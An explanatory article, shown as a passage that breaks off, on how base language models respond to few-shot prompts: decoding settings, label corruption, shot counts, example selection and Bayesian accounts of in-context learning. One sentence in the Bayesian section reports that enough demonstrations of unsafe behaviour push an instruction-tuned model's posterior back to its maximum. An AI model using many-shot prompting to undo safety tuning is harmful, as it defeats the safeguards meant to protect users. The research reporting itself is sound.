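# Few-shot and in-context prompting of base language models for reliable task behaviour

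## Base models and what a prompt does to them

A language model takes the opening of a document and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to make these predictions. Developers run it over trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions as accurate as they can. The chat assistants that most people know are instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further on example answers and ratings of answers so that they do what users ask.

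A base model has had none of that later training, so its user can steer it only through the prompt, meaning all the text that the model has to continue. Since about 2020, researchers have had base models translate, answer trivia questions and do arithmetic by putting a few worked examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. This method takes few resources and leaves the weights unchanged. It also fails in odd ways, many of which make sense once one knows how the model generates text.

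### From probabilities to text

Language models predict tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Most models have a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. These products get extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability of 0 means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely.

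The software generates text by drawing one token, appending it to the text and repeating. Temperature, written T, sets how random the draw is. A token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a token that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 is four times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the smallest set of these whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent.

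Base models tend to fall into repetitive loops, and a repetition penalty counters this by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Two variants are the presence penalty, which deducts a flat amount, and the frequency penalty, which deducts more with each use. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lists these three as the controls that interfaces most commonly offer. They can cause problems when a prompt contains demonstrations, because software that counts the prompt's own tokens will penalise the labels the demonstrations are meant to teach.

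A stop sequence is a string at which the software cuts the text off. It matters because a base model that has finished an answer carries on with the document. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a prompt of example conversations to make base models act as an assistant, with the label "Human:" as the stop sequence. In their test for toxic language, they had to block that label altogether. Otherwise the models also wrote a grateful reply from the human, and these replies lowered the toxicity scores more than the assistant prompt did.

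### What a bare question produces

If a base model's entire prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer "Canberra" is only one plausible continuation, because many kinds of document open with that line. On a quiz sheet, the next line is another question. In a multiple-choice exam it is a list of cities, and on a forum the asker may go on to explain why they want to know. A study page might repeat the question as a heading.

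*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes base models' tendency to answer questions with more questions to the lists of questions in their training data. To avoid this, it recommends writing the start of the desired document, such as "This is a 1000 word essay on...", instead of a request such as "Write me a 1000 word essay on...".

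In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often base models answer a question instead of continuing it. They gave several models 500 competition mathematics problems with no surrounding text. Another model then classified each reply as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the question, regardless of whether the answer was right. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large Chinese model, answered least often. Wrapping the question in a template, a fixed text that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, made the DeepSeek and Llama models answer more often.

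Even when a base model answers a question, its output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose. After "Question: ... Answer:" a base model may well continue with option C and then explain why C is wrong, which would be a good prediction of a textbook page. They searched a public training corpus and found such passages, including one with a common mistake in applying supply and demand. They therefore argue that base models are unsuitable for tests of reasoning, because training rewards them for plausible text and correctness is only incidental.

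This argument is a persuasive warning against reading too much into a wrong answer, since a base model may err only because the prompt resembled a document containing errors. It is a weaker objection to prompting as a practical method, because the user chooses the prompt. If every earlier question in the prompt has a correct answer, a correct answer is also the plausible continuation.

### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

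Demonstrations are the usual way to build such a document. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, fixed the vocabulary. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations:

```
Give the opposite of each word.
hot ->
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single demonstration:

```
Give the opposite of each word.
early -> late
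hot ->
```

A few-shot prompt has several:

```
Give the opposite of each word.
early -> late
empty -> full
brave -> cowardly
hot ->
```

After "cold", the most likely continuation of the few-shot prompt is a new line with another word and another arrow, so the user would set the line break as a stop sequence. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. They used the term "in-context learning" for the way the model's behaviour changes with its prompt while its weights stay the same.

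GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions it had to answer without looking anything up, it got 64.3 per cent right zero-shot, 68.0 per cent one-shot and 71.2 per cent few-shot. The few-shot score was higher than that of any earlier model trained specially for the task and tested under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with size and few-shot scores rose faster, so larger models gained more from demonstrations. Even with demonstrations, the largest model did poorly on some tasks, including some reading comprehension sets and a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

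GPT-3 achieved most of its TriviaQA score without demonstrations, and adding them raised the score by 6.9 points. The zero-shot prompt included an instruction, unlike the bare question in the Australian example. Brown and colleagues left open whether the demonstrations taught GPT-3 anything new or only made clear which of its existing skills to apply.

### Conditioning is not fine-tuning

A base model defines P(X), the probability of any text X. Conditioning the model on a prompt C gives P(X|C), the probability of X as a continuation of C. Fine-tuning on C, which means training the model further on that text, has a different effect, not just a stronger one. It changes the weights so that C and similar text become more probable in general.

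Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with the numbers from 1 to 63. Given this list as a prompt, a language model assigns very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list and started with an empty prompt does not open with 64, because the list it learned begins at 1 and does not contain 64. If someone starts the count, the fine-tuned model will pick up the pattern, and with enough training it becomes very confident about counting, but it never learns to open with 64, 65 and so on, however long the fine-tuning continues.

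A prompt places the model partway through one particular document, while fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about documents in general. The prompt's effect ends when the prompt is removed. Everything in the prompt is evidence about what sort of document it is, including mistakes such as typos, lapses in tone and wrong answers in the demonstrations.

### What "base" means in 2025 and 2026

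Chan and colleagues define a base model as one that has been through pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, and nothing after it. Such a model may still have trained on instruction data. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a phase that uses a smaller amount of better data, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models get instruction data there. *OctoThinker* (2025), which calls the practice "increasingly common", tested a mix with only 1 per cent instruction data. At the other extreme, *FineInstructions* (2026) converted whole pretraining collections into instructions with answers, about 300 billion tokens in the larger case, and trained small models on them from scratch. These models were trained only to predict the next token, but every document they learned from was an instruction followed by its answer.

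Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave an answer to every mathematics problem when prompted without a template. On five mathematics benchmarks, the specialised base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent when given only the question and 23.8 per cent when also given four demonstrations. A smaller version averaged 33.1 per cent without demonstrations and 19.7 per cent with them. Removing the few-shot prompt therefore raised scores by roughly 60 per cent, the reverse of what happened with GPT-3. The conversation template that helped the Llama and DeepSeek models reduced the 7B model's average to 0.0 per cent.

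Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained on questions and answers joined into single texts. This hypothesis is well supported, since Alibaba has said that it included question-answer pairs from its chat models in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. The problems are also public, however, and earlier exposure to them could produce much the same behaviour. In either case, the model does not need a special prompt to answer questions, so a prompting technique that works on it may do nothing for a model that does need one.

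A few base models are still released without instruction data. In early 2026, the American company Arcee AI wrote in *Trinity Large* that most "base" releases have "some instruction data baked in", and published a checkpoint called TrueBase that has none. It is a snapshot of a 400-billion-weight model after the first 10 trillion of 17 trillion training tokens. A checkpoint with no instruction data can still have been trained on text generated by other models. Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full run, and only 7 trillion tokens of training remained after the snapshot. If the full run used all of that text, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

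Access to base models has shifted from paid services to downloads. OpenAI used to sell two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Its *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as their shutdown date and recommended chat models as replacements, and by November neither was on its list of upcoming shutdowns. The base models still available to outsiders are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. One of these, TrueBase, has a permissive licence. Some are very large. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 685 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 goes up to 405 billion. Running a model that size takes a rack of expensive hardware or a hosting company that offers a completion endpoint, an interface that returns a continuation rather than a chat reply.

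Base models are used mostly by researchers. Many use them as the starting point for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that most open projects of this kind began from Qwen2.5, which already followed instructions well. Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* lists probing, ablation studies and fine-tuning as intended uses, and VentureBeat adds audits in regulated industries. Base models are also good at sounding like people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared model writing with human writing and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall.

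### Four meanings of "reliable"

Claims that a prompt "works reliably" run together several properties, and a prompt can have one without the others.

The usual claim about a prompted base model is that it is correct on average. GPT-3, for example, scored 71.2 per cent on TriviaQA, so about 29 in every hundred of its answers were wrong, and the score does not identify which.

Another is stability across equivalent prompts, meaning that the result stays the same when wording or layout changes in ways that don't matter to a human reader. Base models often lack this stability. Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of one word-prediction test affected scores much more than their whole assistant prompt did.

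A base model's answers can also vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model simulate 60 participants rating how winning or losing small sums would feel. Of 4,626 usable replies, 191 repeated the sum of money in the prompt. On average the model rated gains as more intense than equal losses, but only 62 per cent of the simulated participants showed that pattern. Setting the temperature to 0 would remove most of this variation but would not correct wrong answers.

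Finally, a prompt may have to keep the model in character over a long text, as the speaker or author whose words it is predicting. Short tests reveal little about whether it can. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, found that the longer outputs of base models tend to be more predictable per token than the shorter ones, which suggests growing redundancy, while instruction-tuned models mostly show the opposite trend. This is more a measure of redundancy than of character, but it suggests that length itself makes the task harder. Longer texts also give the model more chances to slip. If slips are independent, a prompt that yields an acceptable reply 95 per cent of the time gets through a conversation of 20 replies without a slip only about 36 per cent of the time. In a base model they probably aren't independent, because a slip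 stays in the text and becomes part of the prompt for everything after it.

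## What a model takes from the examples it is shown

Researchers have tested whether demonstrations teach a model anything new by corrupting one part of them at a time and measuring how much scores fall.

### The parts of a demonstration

Suppose a prompt asks a base model to sort restaurant reviews:

```
The soup arrived cold. -> negative
Best meal we have had all year. -> positive
Our waiter forgot the order twice. ->
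```

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides demonstrations like these into four parts. The inputs show what kind of text to expect, here short comments about restaurants. The labels show the set of possible answers. The layout shows that an answer follows each input, and the pairing shows which answer belongs to which input.

They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. Five were base models, including GPT-3, and the sixth was MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from demonstrations. They ran each model with two scoring methods. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though the two largest models were tested on only six of them,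 and each prompt normally held 16 demonstrations.

Min and colleagues replaced every correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, to break the pairing between inputs and labels. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. They also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, kept 97 per cent of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

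Changing the other parts of the demonstrations usually lowered scores more. In three of the four set-ups tested, replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method, which never has to produce a label. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, scores were about as low as with no demonstrations, or lower. Min and colleagues concluded that models learn these tasks in pretraining and that demonstrations mostly bring out what the models already learned. A user who has inputs but no labels can therefore get much of the benefit of demonstrations by attaching labels at random.

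### Where correct labels matter

Random labels are a milder test than they sound, because when a task has two possible answers, about half of the labels are right by chance. The effect also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion weights, using 17 classification datasets. It fitted the line y = β₀ + β₁s, where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁ averaged 0.309 for the direct method, so going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and the accuracy gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points with GPT-J.

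The same work defines a ratio for how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on the labels being right:

(correct-label score − random-label score) / (correct-label score − zero-shot score)

If a model scores 50 with no demonstrations, 60 with random labels and 70 with correct ones, the ratio is 0.5. Models were least sensitive to wrong labels on tasks they could barely do, so some of the insensitivity that Min and colleagues found may come from tasks on which no labels would have helped. The channel method and more detailed task descriptions also reduced sensitivity.

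Accuracy can also miss the damage done by random labels, because a model may still choose the right label but with less confidence. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the log-probability of the correct label. For the 70-billion-weight base version of Llama 2, random labels lowered it by 0.51 on a set of film reviews, so the typical probability of the correct label fell by about 40 per cent. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the log-probability.

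A harsher test flips the labels, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this on six binary classification tasks and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would score 0 per cent, and one that guessed would score 50. Google's PaLM, a base model with up to 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31 per cent, while the GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, dropped from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, but Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell clearly below chance.

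Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM gives the best evidence on instruction tuning, because both start from the same base model. Tuning made the model less likely to give "positive" a new meaning, but better at using meaningless labels. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. Replacing the labels greatly reduced the performance of small models but had little effect on large models of all kinds.

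Even large base models follow flipped labels less readily than normal ones. Kossen and colleagues found that models predicted flipped labels better than chance but with less certainty than normal ones, and that adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first and then made no difference. A user would probably do better to invent a new label than to give a familiar word an unusual meaning.

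### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, 2023) distinguished two effects that demonstrations can have. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows and applies what it learned in pretraining. Separate lists of inputs and labels would work as well as pairs for this. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to answers, so it needs the pairs.

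Pan and colleagues measured the two effects, recognition and learning, on 16 classification datasets with base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They isolated recognition by using random labels in the prompts. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt.

Recognition worked even in the smallest models. With eight examples, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights beat chance by about 10 points, and neither larger models nor more examples improved recognition much. Learning depended heavily on both model size and the number of examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models, given 16 examples, did as well as they did with normal labels. Learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one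 sentence follows from another.

This explains most of the disagreement about labels. Min and colleagues worked mainly with models of up to 13 billion weights, 16 examples and familiar tasks, where performance depends mostly on recognition. Wei and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion weights with 16 examples for each label, and their flipped and arbitrary labels made recognition of little use. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse few-shot performance.

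Arbitrary labels do not quite prove that a model has learned a new task. A model that learns to use "foo" for "negative" still relies on what it learned about sentiment in training, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues devised a cleaner test using private messages between two of them, in which the model had to predict who wrote each message. The training data might have included other authorship puzzles, but it could not have linked these writing styles to these labels. Llama 2 improved as the number of examples grew, and larger versions did better. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B failed to beat chance. Demonstrations can therefore teach a base model something new, at least when the choice is between two answers.

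### How many examples help

If a prompt only has to identify a familiar task, a handful of examples should be enough. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. A task with many unfamiliar labels probably needs more, because ten examples cannot show each of 150 labels once.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested many-shot prompts, which hold dozens to thousands of demonstrations. One model they used was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had adapted to read 80,000 tokens. On five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised its accuracy by 36.8 points on average. The model could output only valid labels, so the gain did not come from learning to avoid invalid ones. On the dataset with the most labels, fine-tuning never beat prompting with the same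 number of examples.

Stronger models benefited less. On the same 151-label set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved at first but levelled off quite early. This time the software did not restrict the output to valid labels, and part of the improvement came from the models producing fewer invalid ones.

Elsewhere, the gains often stop well before the context window is full. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that translation into languages with little training data improved little after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, even in models with million-token context windows. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found that each one's performance rose and then fell as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900.

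Whether more examples help depends partly on the type of task. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Google's Gemini kept improving with more examples on dialogue classification and knowledge tasks, but that reasoning tasks did not benefit. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found no gain from using hundreds of examples instead of a few on mathematics and science questions. In one case, many-shot prompts did worse because more answers were in the wrong format. The paper recommends many-shot prompts for adapting a model to a specific task, not for general skills that pretraining already covers.

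How much a model gains from more examples also depends on its training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that, on prediction from tables of data, going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8 per cent and GPT-5-mini by 4.7 per cent. A model specially trained on this kind of prompt improved by more than 15 per cent.

Very large sets of labels remain a problem. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) tested open base models of about 7 billion weights, alongside commercial models, on tasks with many labels and found that they struggled with long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues reply that short prompts failed on the same tasks, and that on one of them accuracy was near zero at every length. These tasks are therefore poor evidence about the effect of length, but a user who faces one still can't rely on a long prompt to solve it.

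A model can also learn patterns the user did not intend from extra examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and the base model GPT-Neo 2.7B prompts in which one label always came with long texts and the other with short ones. The models generally began to use length as a clue at around eight examples, and the effect tended to grow with more examples.

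### The 2026 study of shot counts

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Dwivedi and Soni tested five instruction-tuned models with small numbers of examples. The models sorted 200 news articles into four categories at temperature 0. The scores below are F1 averaged over the categories. Missed articles and false alarms both lower F1, which has a maximum of 1.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
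|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Dwivedi and Soni see four patterns here. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini did well without examples and made small gains with them that could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly until it was given one example, then its score fell sharply at eight. Llama 4 Scout did its best with no examples and was erratic once they were added. Llama 3.3 70B followed a U-shaped curve. It had the best zero-shot score of the five models, lost 0.27 with two examples, and recovered only part of that with more.

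They suggest that a few examples lead the 70B model to deliberate, and that more examples return it to short answers. They did not test this, and the design allows a simpler explanation. Fewer than four examples cannot cover all four categories, so they may make some answers seem more likely than others. But the instruction did list all four, and the two commercial models coped.

The 70B scores also depend on how the software read the replies. The original parser failed on up to 76 per cent of them, and with five examples it gave a score of 0.256 where the corrected one gave 0.785. The published explanation is not quite consistent with the original code, which searches for a category name anywhere in the reply and so should have found "World" in the sample reply it supposedly failed to read. That reply is also longer than the study's limit of 20 tokens. Because the study used one dataset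 and one fixed selection of examples, it is weak evidence for four general types, though it is good evidence that the best number of examples varies between models.

### Why examples can hurt reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends describing the problem and the output format without examples. The paper does not explain the effect, but experiments on smaller models suggest a cause.

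*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three tuned models on school mathematics problems. Mathstral, which was tuned for mathematical reasoning, got 83.8 per cent right when given only the problem. With worked solutions from the dataset as demonstrations, it got at most 74.2 per cent. With correct solutions that Mathstral itself had written, it got 83.6 per cent. The drop therefore came from having to imitate someone else's way of writing out a solution, since the mere presence of examples did little harm.

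Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model, did benefit from examples, rising from 67.3 per cent with the bare problem to as much as 80.3 per cent with the dataset's solutions, because without guidance it sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. But it scored 81.4 per cent with no examples when its reply began with "Let's think step by step". *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also finds that worked examples mainly help recent strong models to format their answers correctly. Solutions written by more advanced models, including DeepSeek-R1, did not improve these models' reasoning either.

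Base models can have the same problem, as the Qwen2.5-Math results showed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a new base model, found that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised base models' scores on a standard mathematics test. On harder problems, demonstrations could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers used none. Because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts, the developers generated many attempts per problem and counted how often at least one succeeded. Two recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, could solve difficult problems this way. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without demonstrations, so omitting them is not safe for every base model.

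### Choosing the examples

The most common way to choose examples is by similarity to the query. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the labelled examples whose numbers are closest to the query's. A version that needs less computation counts shared words instead. Other methods select a varied set that represents the whole task, or train a separate model to pick examples that have proved useful.

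Choosing examples similar to the input helps far more when the prompt is short. On a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing examples by shared words beat random choice by 51.5 points when the prompt held a single example. A random example usually has the wrong label, while a similar one often has the label the model needs. With 1,500 examples the advantage shrank to 4.9 points, presumably because a large random set already contains similar cases.

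Another experiment by Bertsch and colleagues fits this explanation. They limited the model's attention so that it processed each demonstration together with only nearby ones, while the query could still draw on all of them. Groups of 50 examples were enough to recover 95 per cent of normal accuracy on the banking questions. They infer that the model mainly draws on the most relevant examples rather than building a general rule from the whole set.

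Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, compared three selection methods on five tasks. One picks the nearest examples and one aims for variety. The third starts from near neighbours and picks the arrangement that lets the model encode the answer most compactly. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Nearest | Varied | Most compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 54.4 |
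| GPT-J | 63.9 | 50.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 70.9 |

On average, the choice of method mattered much more for the two older base models than for Qwen2 and Llama 3. But it still made a large difference to Qwen2 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, where the model scored 68.2 per cent with the nearest examples and 51.6 per cent with the varied ones.

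Choosing new examples for every query takes extra computation, because the model has to process a new prompt each time, whereas it can process a fixed set once and reuse the result. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that researchers who use many-shot prompts therefore tend to pick one random set and keep it. In the longest prompts that Bertsch and colleagues tried, a fixed random set scored at most 5 points lower than examples chosen by similarity. The set needs to be well mixed, since sorting 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. For a short prompt on a task with many possible answers, searching for similar examples is worth the extra computation.

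## Theories and mechanisms of learning from a prompt

Demonstrations with random labels work surprisingly well on familiar tasks, yet large models can also learn a new labelling from demonstrations. A theory of in-context learning has to explain both. One theory describes the model's computation as Bayesian inference, and another as something like gradient descent. A separate line of research has looked for the components inside models that carry out in-context learning.

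### Inferring the task

Bayesian inference gives more weight to hypotheses that make the observed evidence more likely. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this rule to prompts. Their explanation starts from the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model must infer early on that the text is a biography to predict it well. Xie and colleagues call the hidden source of a document's structure a concept. The lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" make an odd document, but each fits the biography concept, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to the continuation "Polish".

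Their formula for the prediction is:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The left side is the probability of a continuation given the prompt. On the right, p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability the continuation would have if a particular concept were known to be correct, and p(concept | prompt) is the posterior probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral adds up the product of these two factors over all concepts, so the prediction is an average weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept), where p(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in training.

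Suppose a prompt has only two possible readings. The task that the user intends has a prior of 0.1, a rival reading has 0.9, and each demonstration is four times likelier under the intended task. Every demonstration then multiplies the odds by four:

| Demonstrations | Odds, intended to rival | Posterior of the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 |
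| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 256 : 9 | 0.97 |

All four demonstrations provide the same amount of evidence, but the second one raises the probability of the intended task above one half. If each interpretation of the task implies a single answer and the temperature is 0, the user sees the output stay the same after one demonstration and change completely after two.

Ambiguous demonstrations don't change the odds between the tasks they fit. "France -> Paris" fits "name the capital" and "name the largest city" equally well, so even a hundred examples of that kind would not help distinguish them. A single "Australia -> Canberra" is nearly enough to identify the task as "name the capital". If each demonstration is only 1.2 times likelier under the intended task, the user in the worked example would need 13 of them to raise that task's probability above one half.

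Real prompts also contain misleading evidence where one example follows another, because no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the model's top answer will still be the best one for the intended task, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from these transitions. Longer examples help, and the inputs count as evidence along with the labels, which fits the finding that random labels often do little harm. Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as locating a concept that the model already has, which is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

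### How well the Bayesian account holds up

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models that they trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text. They generated the text from five concepts, each with its own rules for what tends to follow what. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Models trained on a single concept, or on text with random transitions, gained nothing from examples. The experiment also reproduced some oddities of real models: reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, and in some settings the models did better with no examples than with a few.

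The models failed on prompts from concepts that were missing from their training text. This doesn't show that a prompt can never teach anything new, and the private-messages experiment by Kossen and colleagues suggests that it can. Training on only five concepts gives a model little basis for inferring a sixth. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to cover this. It models behaviour as a weighted average of two strategies, one suited to the exact tasks seen in training and one suited to the wider family they came from, with weights that depend on training.

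The Bayesian account also predicts the shape of the curve as examples accumulate. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived this formula for the probability of the next demonstration after n of them:

p = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the intended and rival tasks, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a demonstration under each, and K measures how much evidence the model gets from one demonstration. Setting K to 1 gives the same updating as in the table above.

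Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian formula with three curves not based on a theory of learning. On small models trained on artificial text, they fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the data and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of the others. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, however, most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but do not claim to have proved that models perform it.

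They also fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations of that behaviour, the posterior still rose to its maximum. On this reading, tuning mainly changes how many examples are needed to elicit a behaviour. In the artificial setting, though, training on preferences between pairs of answers also changed the models' knowledge of each task.

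In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models depart from Bayesian updating. They gave models the results of 50 simulated coin flips and had them generate more. A Bayesian observer who treats flips as independent learns nothing from flips it generates itself, so its average prediction should not drift. Over 25 generated flips, most models passed, with the instruction-tuned GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures became more frequent over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, GPT-3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B all clearly failed, while the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 passed in one setting but deviated in others.

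Falck and colleagues take this as a refutation of the Bayesian hypothesis. It does refute the version in which a model treats examples as independent draws whose order carries no information. But the parts of a document are not independent and their order matters, as it also does for the concepts in Xie and colleagues' theory. A base model could therefore be roughly Bayesian about which document it is in and still fail the coin test. This doesn't help users much, because the examples in a few-shot prompt usually are independent and users want the model to treat them that way.

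### Gradient descent inside the prompt

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a model, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In the rival theory, a model does something similar with its demonstrations while it processes the prompt, without changing its stored weights.

The idea relies on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. In each layer, components called attention heads compare tokens and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, in proportion to how well they match.

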